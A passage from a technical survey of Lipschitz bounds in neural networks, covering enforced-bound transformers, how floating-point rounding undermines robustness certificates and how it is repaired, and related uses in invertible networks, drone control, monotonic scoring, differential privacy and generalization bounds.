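For t = 10, the output changes 67 times as fast as the input, and for t = 100, about 6,667 times as fast. Since t has no upper limit, no constant bounds this rate for all inputs. The slope contains t² because t determines both how strongly the attention weights shift and how far apart the averaged numbers are. Making the trained matrices smaller, or even orthogonal, doesn't produce a finite bound, since a larger t makes up for the change. A finite bound requires either a limit on the size of the vectors or a different kind of attention.

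### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) cap the size of the token vectors at the input and the norm of every weight matrix. From these limits they calculate how large the vectors can get in each layer. They also divide the dot products in attention by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d, which makes attention less sensitive to changes in its input.

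Residual connections also need to change, because each block x + g(x) can double the bound even if g has Lipschitz constant 1, so 20 blocks can multiply it by about a million. Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average of x and g(x), which has constant at most 1 if g does.

The choice of optimizer affects how easily training can keep the weights within their limits. The Muon optimizer makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay with strength λ shrinks a matrix by the factor 1 − λη at each step, so a norm of w becomes at most (1 − λη)w + η. With Muon, ordinary weight decay therefore keeps a norm that starts at or below 1/λ from exceeding it, so the limit is 10 when λ = 0.1. AdamW, the more common optimizer, doesn't guarantee this. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with Muon and a cap on its singular values had a Lipschitz bound of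 15.2, while a network trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8 at the same accuracy of about 45%. These bounds, from Newhouse and colleagues, use the root mean square to measure changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the Euclidean ones above.

A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's works, correctly predicted 60% of tokens in held-out text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published model without a bound, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the published model may not have been carefully tuned.

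The approach failed on a larger task, a benchmark based on NanoGPT, which reproduces the language model GPT-2. The transformers had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text.

| Limit on the weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

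Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline only by raising the bound from 10 to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as much text. At that bound, even a gap of 100 between the two highest logits would certify a radius of only about 10⁻²⁶². The network is probably far less sensitive than the bound allows, since its activations stayed small on a batch of 393,000 tokens, but a sample of activations can't prove a smaller bound.

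## Whether the guarantee holds for the program that runs

The product bound and the certified radius come from theorems about real numbers, but computers work with rounded ones. A common format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and every operation rounds its result to the nearest number of that form. Because of rounding, a proof of robustness can be about any of three things:

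- the ideal network, which has the trained weights and computes with exact real numbers
- the certifier's own calculation, which turns weights and logits into a bound and a decision
- the executed network, which rounds after every operation

A certifier that rounds in the wrong direction can produce a certificate that is false even for the ideal network. Eliminating every error in the certifier would still not guarantee that the certificate holds for the executed network.

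Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a method theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the ideal network and practically sound if they hold for the executed one. Their simplest example is the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Computed from left to right in float32, it gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and rounds to 2²⁴. In float64, which keeps 53 digits, it gives 1. Subtracting first gives 1 in both formats. An executed network's output therefore depends on the number format and the order of additions, and that order can change between runs on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, programs that prove robustness by analyzing a network's layers in detail, and found none practically sound.

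### The certifier's own calculation

A linear classifier is the simplest case. Its certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, so a computed radius that is even slightly too large reaches past the boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such errors in random linear classifiers. With enough inputs per classifier, they found that changing the input within the computed radius could change the prediction in about half of all cases. The share fell to about 5% when they also required a rigorous upper bound on the length of the change to the input.

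Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't reliable, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. In one constructed example with very large inputs, it grew to about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic instead. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The lower limit of the radius is then safe to use. With this change, their search found no more errors in the random classifiers.

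Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoid rounding altogether. They wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program approves a list of logits at radius ε, no input within ε of the one that produced them has a different predicted class.

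The program uses the same pairwise constants as GloRo networks, and three techniques keep them from coming out too small:

1. Every number is a fraction with a numerator and denominator of unlimited length, so addition and multiplication never round.
2. Gram iteration bounds each spectral norm from above. Its fractions would soon become unmanageably long, so the program cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm.
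3. Most square roots aren't fractions, so the program uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. If the first estimate is too high, no later one is too low.

The proof takes some textbook facts as given, for example that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

#### A network with two weights

Tobler and colleagues compared their program with the one that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo networks. One test network has a single input x and two logits, t·x and −t·x, where t ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ is the smallest positive number that float32 stores at full precision. The prediction is class 1 for positive x and class 2 for negative x. The difference between the logits is 2t·x, so the true pairwise Lipschitz constant is 2t, or about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸.

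The GloRo program computed a constant of 0, probably because finding a vector's length involves squaring its entries, and t² is far below the smallest positive number float32 can represent. With a constant of 0, the program certified every output at every radius, even at x = 0, which lies exactly on the decision boundary.

The verified program gives about 7.3 × 10⁻¹². This comes from Heron's method, which starts at 1 and roughly halves its estimate each round while the true root is much smaller than the estimate. It stops when a round changes the estimate by no more than 10⁻¹¹, which happens at 2⁻³⁷ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻¹². The bound is about 3 × 10²⁶ times too large and certifies almost nothing for this network, but it is a true upper bound.

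Tobler and colleagues also found two ordinary bugs in the GloRo program. The first made the program certify any input whose logits were all equal, and the second made power iteration underestimate the norms of layers with small weights. To show the effect of the second bug, they rescaled the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network without changing its function. The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, where networks trained for certified robustness reach about 63%. Tobler and colleagues could change the prediction within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

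On normally trained GloRo networks, the verified program certifies almost as many images as the unverified one. It certifies 95.74% of the MNIST test images at radius 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program, and 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.141, 0.3 points fewer. Computing the norms in exact fractions is slow, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds to certify.

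The Dafny proof covers the ideal network and the certifier's calculation. Its specification describes the network as computing with real numbers, and Tobler and colleagues leave rounding in the executed network to future work.

### Why an executed network has no Lipschitz constant

A function can have a Lipschitz constant only if two outputs converge whenever their inputs do. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding violates this condition, because it can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close their inputs are.

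Adding 1 to a number is enough to show the effect. The exact function x + 1 has Lipschitz constant 1. In float32, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. If x is 2⁻²⁴, the sum lies exactly halfway between these two numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 1. If x is the next float32 number, which is larger by 2⁻⁴⁷, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output has changed 2²⁴ times as much as the input, or about 17 million times. (Since there are only finitely many float32 numbers, a largest such ratio does exist, but it is far too large to be useful.)

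A larger constant can't account for rounding, because a certificate requires the margin to exceed the constant times ε, and this product shrinks to zero with ε while the rounding error doesn't.

### Do loose bounds leave enough room for rounding?

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had already shown that rounding made two verifiers unsound. Murray notes that such attacks had worked against complete verifiers, which never underestimate a network's robustness and so leave no margin for error. Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate robustness, often by a lot, so one might expect the gap to absorb a rounding error in the seventh digit.

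Murray tested this idea on Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier and their three GloRo networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. A counterexample is a certified input paired with a second input within the certified distance that the executed network classifies differently. A search close to the decision boundary stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each network. The radii ranged from roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

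This range is about what one would expect from float32. Neighboring float32 numbers near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so if two logits of that size differ by only 10⁻⁶, rounding can reverse their order. The radii of the counterexamples also changed with the format. They were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ for float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, and at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for float64.

Changes this small have no practical importance, so Murray also searched at the radii people use, which are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for the three datasets. Murray started from each certified test image and looked within the radius for another ordinary image that the executed network classified differently, but found none. The search could have missed some, but few or none are likely to exist. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at the two images must together exceed the amount by which the first image passed the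 check plus the amount by which the bound overstates the fall in the margin. For these networks the errors are tiny, and most images pass comfortably.

So the objection holds for ordinary networks at ordinary radii. But the certificate does not establish that the rounding errors are small. Murray showed this by altering the networks' biases so that rounding errors in the outputs grew about a millionfold, while the ideal networks' margins hardly changed. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3.

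This time, at the usual radii, the search refuted the certificates of 24 ordinary test images from MNIST (0.25% of the certified images), 204 from Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 from CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher.

The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals because spectral norms don't depend on the biases. For the ideal network, ignoring the biases can make the product bound too loose but never false. In the executed network, however, biases affect the size of the numbers the computer rounds, and larger numbers have larger rounding errors. A certificate can therefore be reliable for one network and false for another with the same norms and nearly the same margins.

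### Bounding the rounding error separately

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. Let K be the pairwise constant for the predicted class and a rival. The argument compares an input x with any other input x′ within ε of it:

1. At x, the lead in the executed network differs from the lead in the ideal network by at most some amount E₀.
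2. Between x and x′, the lead in the ideal network falls by at most K·ε.
3. At x′, the two networks' leads differ by at most some amount E₁.

The executed network therefore keeps its prediction throughout the ball if, for every rival,

lead at x > K·ε + E₀ + E₁.

E₁ must hold for every point in the ball, so the certifier can't find it by running the network. It calculates two numbers for each layer instead. The first, r, limits the length of the ideal layer's output for any input in the ball. The second, D, limits how far the executed layer's output can be from the ideal one. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, leaving out some very small terms, they are

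r_new = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖

D_new = ‖W‖·D + (n + 1)·u·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32 and |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The calculation starts with r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0. In the formula for D, the first term is the error from earlier layers, stretched by at most the spectral norm, and the others are the layer's new rounding errors. The biases now count, because large biases increase r and therefore D. A similar formula for the last layer gives E₁, and repeating the calculation with ε = 0 gives E₀. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.

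For the small network at (1, 0.2), with 0.2 rounded to float32 and ε = 0.1, the lead is 2.4 and K·ε is 0.949. E₀ and E₁ add up to about 0.000007, so the input passes easily. The largest radius that the check can certify shrinks by less than 0.000001. But if the lead were 10⁻⁶ at an input of similar length, the check would fail at every radius.

Murray's certifier rejected all the counterexamples for the ordinary networks. It certified no images at all for the altered networks at the usual radii.

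#### Tightening the bound with measurements

The bound D uses the worst case at every layer. Before deploying a network, its owner can get a better estimate by also running it in float64, where even the worst-case error bound is negligible. The measured difference between the two runs at x, plus the float64 error bound, can replace D. The measured lengths of the layers' outputs, increased by the most they could grow within the ball, can replace r.

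### The cost in certified accuracy and time

The table shows Murray's figures for certified robust accuracy. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Dataset | Radius | Ideal network | float32 | float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
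| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its inputs, which are long relative to the radius. The size of the network doesn't explain it, because the network for the 62 EMNIST classes has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input, while K·ε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than K·ε for CIFAR-10 and 8% of K·ε for EMNIST.

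In float64, accounting for rounding cost no certificates at all. In float16, the method certified nothing.

Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in the norm calculation with float64 arithmetic and tracked its rounding errors. This cut the time for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds, and the resulting norms agree with the exact ones to about ten digits. Certifying an input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

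Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier that also accounts for rounding, and ran ERAN on a graphics processor. ERAN's own float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image datasets, so Murray built a more generous version that counts only part of the rounding error. This version took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image. Its certified robust accuracy on MNIST was 96.73%, slightly higher than that of Murray's method, but on CIFAR-10 it was only 3.00%, down from 41.26% for the ideal network.

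The two programs prove different things. ERAN limits the change to each pixel, and Murray chose that limit so that ERAN had to cover only part of the Euclidean ball, which is easier. But ERAN's original float32 setting covers any rounding rule, while Murray's theorem assumes rounding to the nearest number. The results are good evidence that a separate error term loses fewer certificates on networks of this kind, but they come from a single evaluation by the developer of one of the programs.

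### What remains unverified

Murray proved the theory for the executed network in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and there is no proof that it follows the theory. On three image networks, its calculations for the ideal network exactly match those of Tobler and colleagues' certifier, whose code is verified for the ideal network. Murray audited the parts of the Python program that deal with rounding. Generative AI helped write both the proofs and the Python code. This is less of a concern for the proofs because Rocq checks them, although a person still has to confirm that the theorems state what they should.

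The theory also assumes that the computer uses standard floating-point arithmetic, in which very small results lose digits gradually. The machine-learning library TensorFlow instead replaces such results with zero in float32. Murray worked out how to adjust the bounds for this, but hasn't checked the adjustment in Rocq. One of the problems that Szász and colleagues raised is the order of additions within a matrix product. It matters less here because the error formula holds for any order, but the Rocq proof covers only additions performed one after another.

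The theory does not cover specialized hardware that merges several operations or mixes number formats. It also does not cover residual connections or activations, such as tanh, that need rounding. It probably covers convolutions, since they are linear, but the Python program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Most of the larger certified image classifiers, including LipNeXt, therefore have guarantees only for the ideal network.

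## Other guarantees and predictions drawn from weight norms

A certified radius limits how far the logits can move when the input changes. Researchers have applied the same kind of limit to other quantities, including the slope of a score, the error of a drone's controller and the effect of one person's data on a training step. Each proof requires only a bound on how much some quantity changes, and the norms of the weight matrices supply that bound. These proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding is a problem for them too.

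### Running a residual network backward

A residual block computes y = x + g(x). Nobody can recover x from y if two inputs give the same y. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, rule this out for blocks whose branch g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, because then

‖y − y′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x′‖.

A residual block computes y = x + g(x). If the branch g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction L of the distance between two inputs, so different inputs have different outputs. The input x can be recovered from y by using y as the first guess and repeatedly replacing the guess with y − g(guess). Each round multiplies the distance between the guess and x by at most L.

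For example, let the branch be the small network divided by ten, so that g(x) = 0.3·ReLU(x) and the product bound is 0.9. The block turns (1, 0.2) into (1.3, 0.26). Starting from that output, the successive guesses for the input are (0.91, 0.182), (1.027, 0.205), (0.992, 0.198) and so on. The fifth is within 0.001 of the original input. Behrmann and colleagues bound the error after n rounds by Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the length of the first correction. With the product bound of 0.9 as L, this guarantees an error below 0.001 only after 79 rounds.

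Behrmann and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 54 residual blocks and limited the norm of each convolution to c. With c = 0.9 it misclassified 6.78% of test images, compared with 6.69% for the same architecture without the limit. With c = 0.5 the error rate was 8.71%. Power iteration can underestimate the norms during training, so they checked them afterward with a singular value decomposition. After 5 to 20 rounds of the inverse iteration, the recovered images looked identical to the originals. The iteration failed on the CIFAR-10 network without the limit but worked on an MNIST network without it, so a constant below 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary.

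An inverse can exist and still be very sensitive to errors. The inverse of one block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). A branch with three convolutions of norm 0.9 has L ≤ 0.729, so inverting the block magnifies an error by at most 3.7. Over 54 blocks, these bounds multiply to about 4 × 10³⁰, which is too large to be a useful guarantee of stability. In practice the inverse seems to behave much better. *Invertible Residual Networks* proposed using it for inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an object from indirect measurements. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) uses it this way and reports that 10 to 20 rounds usually give small reconstruction errors.

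Invertible networks can also assign a probability density to an image. This requires knowing how much each block expands or shrinks volumes, which is the determinant of I + J, where J is the Jacobian of g. Because J has norm below 1, the logarithm of the determinant equals a series that converges:

trace(J) − trace(J²)/2 + trace(J³)/3 − …

When both inputs to the example block are positive, the first three partial sums are 0.6, 0.51 and 0.528, and the exact value is ln(1.69) ≈ 0.525. Behrmann and colleagues' model used 3.45 bits per dimension to encode CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the 3.35 used by Glow, a specialized generative model.

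### A drone with a learned correction

Near the ground, air from a drone's rotors pushes it upward with a force that simple formulas predict poorly. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to predict this force from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and motor commands. The controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it commands the rotors to produce.

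The prediction and the motor commands depend on each other, so the controller predicts the force from the previous command. Let B be the matrix that converts squared motor speeds into thrust and torque, and let Lₐ be the network's Lipschitz constant. Each update multiplies the difference between two possible commands by at most ‖B⁻¹‖·Lₐ. If this number is below 1 and the drone's state stays fixed, the commands converge to a single solution. Shi and colleagues choose a limit for Lₐ in advance and enforce it with spectral normalization.

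The stability proof follows a quantity s that combines the errors in position and velocity. Feedback pulls s toward zero with a strength of at least λ‖s‖, where λ is a gain that the engineer chooses. Using the previous command changes the predicted force by at most Lₐρ‖s‖, where ρ limits how fast the commands change, and the network's prediction can itself be wrong by up to ε_m. So s shrinks whenever

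‖s‖ > ε_m / (λ − Lₐρ).

Suppose λ is 2 and ε_m is 0.3. If Lₐρ is 0.5, the error eventually falls to 0.2 or less. If Lₐρ is 1.7, the proof guarantees only that the error eventually falls to 1 or less. If Lₐρ is above 2, the proof fails.

The proof also needs assumptions about the physical system:

- The planned path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration.
- The command changes by at most ρ‖s‖ from one step to the next.
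- The network's prediction error is at most ε_m for every state and command in the drone's operating range.
- The drone has a separate controller that keeps its tilt close to the desired tilt, and the air exerts only bounded torques on it.

The weights establish none of these. Shi and colleagues support the assumption about commands by noting that the tilt controller and motors update much faster than the position controller. For the prediction error, they rely on the observation that networks tend to do well on data similar to their training data. A network that always predicts zero would pass any norm check but leave the whole ground effect uncorrected.

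In test flights along an ellipse that passed close above a table, the network reduced the height error from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. Without spectral normalization, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to crashes. The flights are good evidence that the controller works under similar conditions, but they can't confirm that the prediction error stays within a limit in every state.

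### Scores that can only rise

A lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk of default, all else being equal. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, build such guarantees into a network. They start with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and add a linear term:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the chosen inputs)

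The slope of f in each chosen input then lies between 0 and 2λ, so f never falls when that input rises. If f should never rise with an input, one reverses that input's sign.

In the small network, the lead of class 1 over class 2 is 3·ReLU(x₁) − 3·ReLU(x₂), which falls as x₂ rises. Adding 3x₂ makes the lead flat for positive x₂. But a layer-by-layer bound gives λ = 9 instead of 3, and adding 9x₂ makes the lead rise with a slope of at least 6 everywhere. The guarantee still holds with a loose bound, but the looseness can prevent the network from fitting data with a gentler slope.

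Nolte and colleagues measure input changes by the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate. With Euclidean length, f would still be monotonic, because no entry of a gradient is larger than the gradient's length, although they write that the construction doesn't work with other measures. But f could no longer be flat in two chosen inputs at once, because g would need a slope of −λ in both, and that gradient has length 1.41λ, above the limit of λ. Using the full allowed slope also requires a suitable activation, so they use GroupSort instead of ReLU.

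The resulting networks can be tiny. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another offense within two years, a network with 37 parameters reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for an earlier certified method that used 23,112. The guarantee covers the direction in which 4 of the 13 inputs affect the prediction, so it isn't evidence that the predictions are fair.

#### Selecting particle collisions

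The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses this design to decide which proton collisions to keep. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes a selection system that reduces 4 terabytes of data per second to 10 gigabytes. The system permanently discards the rest, so a bad selection rule could destroy evidence of an unknown particle.

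Two LHCb networks, each with hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units, identify decays of particles that contain a beauty quark. These particles typically travel about a centimeter before they decay. Unknown particles might travel further, and an ordinary network may reject them because nothing like them appeared in training. Four of the nine inputs to one of the LHCb networks describe momentum across the beam and how far the particle tracks miss the collision point, and the network's score can't fall when any of these four rises. The Lipschitz bound also limits how much the score can change when measurements shift within the detector's normal precision.

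In simulations of a decay left out of training, the constrained network kept more of the particles that had traveled unusually far than an unconstrained network of the same size did. It still kept fewer at the largest distances. The guarantee holds only if the other inputs stay the same, but traveling further changes several inputs at once, including some without a monotonicity constraint.

### Limiting what one training example can reveal

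A trained network can reveal details of individual training examples. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that adding or removing one example change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small number δ. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not a distance. A common rule of thumb accepts ε up to 10, but the guarantee at 10 is mild, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

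The standard method, DP-SGD, adds random noise to every gradient step. The noise must be large enough to hide the largest effect that one example could have, so the method first shortens, or clips, every example's gradient to a fixed maximum length. Clipping takes extra time and memory and distorts the average gradient. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, calculate a limit from the weights instead. For each weight matrix of a ReLU network, the length of the gradient is at most

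(longest possible input to the layer) × (norms of all later layers) × (Lipschitz constant of the loss).

Suppose the small network's inputs have length at most 1. Cross-entropy has a Lipschitz constant of √2 with respect to the logits, so the gradient for W₁ has length at most 1 · 3 · √2 ≈ 4.24. The inputs to W₂ have length at most 3 and no layers follow it, so the gradient for W₂ also has length at most 4.24. The full gradient therefore has length at most √(4.24² + 4.24²) = 6. In a batch of 100 examples, one example changes the average gradient by at most 6/100 = 0.06, and the standard deviation of the noise is a chosen multiple of this bound.

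The method needs inputs of bounded length, a Lipschitz loss, and a correction after each step that returns the weights to their norm limits. The gradient bound and the noise grow exponentially with depth if the layers' norms are above 1, while the gradients vanish if the norms are below 1. With norms of exactly 1 and no biases, the bound grows only as the square root of the depth, so layers that preserve gradients are useful for private training as well as robustness.

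A loose bound leads to more noise than necessary, which makes the network less accurate but keeps the guarantee. An underestimated norm would lead to too little noise and invalidate the guarantee. Separately, Béthune and colleagues shuffle the data and divide it into batches, but they calculate their reported ε values as if each example had joined each batch independently at random. This is common practice in the field, but it means that their proof doesn't strictly cover the training they ran.

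### Guarantees for every pixel

Segmentation networks assign a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. If the whole network has Lipschitz constant L, each pixel has its own certified radius, margin/(√2·L). Counting the pixels whose radius exceeds the size of an attack gives a valid but pessimistic guarantee, because a single change to the image may not be able to flip all the other pixels at once.

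Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, account for this. An input change of length ε moves the logits of all pixels together by a total length of at most L·ε. Flipping a pixel with radius R requires moving that pixel's logits by at least L·R. Different pixels have different logits, so the squared lengths add up, and an attack can flip a set of pixels only if

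(sum of their squared radii) ≤ ε².

Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii, smallest first, gives the worst case when the running total is compared with ε². If four pixels have radii 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the first two squares add up to 0.0061 and the first three to 0.0125, which is more than ε² = 0.01. At most two pixels can therefore flip, although three have a radius below 0.1. Pixels that are already wrong get a radius of 0, so the count includes them.

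On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the method certified that at least 81.80% of pixels stay correct at ε = 0.1, taking about 0.1 seconds per 1,024 × 1,024 image. A version of randomized smoothing certified 83.13% but took about a minute per image, so Massena and colleagues tested it on only 100 images. At ε = 0.17, smoothing certified 84.84% and their method 77.34%. The two methods used different networks, and the smoothing guarantee has a small probability of being wrong.

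The attacks in this comparison are very small. A change of length 0.1 can alter only 650 of an image's 3.1 million color values by one brightness level each. The guarantee was also weak on a medical task, finding polyps (growths) in images from inside the body. At ε = 0.1, Massena and colleagues could prove only that the network misses at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels, though it may miss far fewer under a real attack.

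### Predicting performance on new data

Researchers also use weight norms to estimate generalization, which is how accurate a network will be on inputs it hasn't seen. Luo and colleagues describe Lipschitz continuity as governing it. The evidence that norm products measure generalization is much weaker than the evidence for the certificates above.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 2017. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term, it bounds the error rate on new data by

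(share of training examples whose correct class leads by at most γ) + B·R / (γ√n),

where γ is any positive margin, n is the number of training examples and B is their typical length. R is the product bound multiplied by a factor that depends on the shape of the weight matrices. In the simplest version, one adds up the lengths of each matrix's rows, divides by its spectral norm, raises the results to the power 2/3, adds them over all layers, and raises the total to the power 3/2.

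This theorem holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples, and it limits the average error on new data from the same source. Unlike a certificate, it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular input, and it doesn't apply if the new data come from a different source.

The bound is also usually above 1, which makes it uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. For the small network, the extra factor is 3.77, so R is about 34. With B = γ = 1, the second term falls below 1 only with more than about 1,150 training examples, although the network has just four nonzero weights. For AlexNet, whose product bound is 36.2 million, the same calculation requires more than 10¹⁵ images even if the margin is as large as the typical input. The ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million.

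#### Do the norms at least rank networks correctly?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if networks with smaller bounds generalized better. To test this, Jiang and coworkers trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks in 2020 with different settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and compared over 40 measures with the gap between training and test accuracy. Many norm-based measures predicted the gap poorly, and some were larger for networks that generalized better. The best predictors overall were measures of how much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights.

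Experiments from 2026 that control the bound directly also give no evidence that a smaller bound is better. The test accuracy of Kuang and colleagues' digit classifiers hardly depended on the target bound, and Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks became more accurate as the limit was loosened. These results show that the product bound alone is a poor guide to accuracy. They don't test the theorem directly, because it also takes the margins into account and can therefore give a better guarantee for a network with a large bound and even larger margins.

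Rescaling the hidden units causes a further problem for any ranking by norms, because it changes the product bound but not a network's errors on new data.

#### The whole spectrum instead of the largest value

Martin and Mahoney take all the singular values of each weight matrix, square them, and fit a power law to the upper end of the distribution, where the number of values near λ falls in proportion to λ^(−α). If α is 2, for example, there are a quarter as many values near 2λ as near λ. In their theory, training builds up correlations among the weights, which lower α, and well-trained networks tend to have a small α.

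In 2021, Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared hundreds of published image and language models using only their weights. Norms tracked the reported accuracy of well-trained models fairly well, but often failed to separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Statistics based on α did better at both tasks. They are therefore useful for comparing models when the training and test data are unavailable, although the correlation may not hold for a new type of model.

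No value of α, however small, is enough by itself to certify a limit on how sensitive a network is. Multiplying a weight matrix by 1,000 leaves α unchanged, but it multiplies all the singular values by 1,000, so the layer can magnify a change in its input 1,000 times as much.

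## What a sensitivity bound cannot establish

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant proves a property only if every function within the bound has that property. Constant functions satisfy every such bound, because their Lipschitz constant is 0. The bound alone can therefore prove only properties that also hold for a network that always gives the same output. Invertibility of a residual block is one such property, because a block with a constant branch just shifts its input. Monotonicity of a score is another, because a constant score never falls. The bound alone cannot prove accuracy, because a classifier that always picks the same class misclassifies every input from the other classes.

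This is part of a broader argument that norm bounds give only a narrow kind of knowledge. The argument has three premises:

1. Some changes to a network turn right answers into wrong ones without affecting its Lipschitz constant.
2. Adding the network's outputs at chosen inputs gives knowledge only inside balls around those inputs.
3. Most properties that people want from a network, such as truthfulness, are not statements about small changes to its input.

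The argument mostly holds, with some useful exceptions.

### Right and wrong networks with the same constant

Swapping the small network's two logits doesn't change its Lipschitz constant of 3, its product bound of 9, or any input's margin or certified radius. But the four test inputs that illustrated certified robust accuracy all belong to class 1, and the swapped network classifies one of them correctly, while the original classified three correctly.

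Adding 10 to the second logit doesn't change the constant either, but the network then assigns all four inputs to class 2.

Rotating or reflecting the input space does not change a network's Lipschitz constant, because it preserves all distances. Scrambling an image's pixels in a fixed order is one such map. A classifier that first scrambles every image this way has the same constant as the original, but it is useless for ordinary photographs.

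The constant alone therefore can't show whether a network has a property that these changes can create or destroy. The weights contain much more information than their norms do. For example, comparing the last matrices of the original and swapped networks reveals the swap. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a fuller analysis, because it doesn't apply to feed-forward networks.

Certified robust accuracy depends on the labels, so it does expose the swapped network. But it can still rank a network that has learned almost nothing above one that has learned more. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, found this with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a classifier labels as positive or negative. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right on 55.7% of them. With a strong penalty on the Lipschitz bound, training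 produced nearly constant classifiers, with 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy. Classifiers whose Lipschitz constant was fixed at 1 reached 62.8% accuracy but only 7.3% certified accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier would score only 10%, so this problem mainly affects tasks with few classes or one very common class.

### What outputs at chosen inputs add

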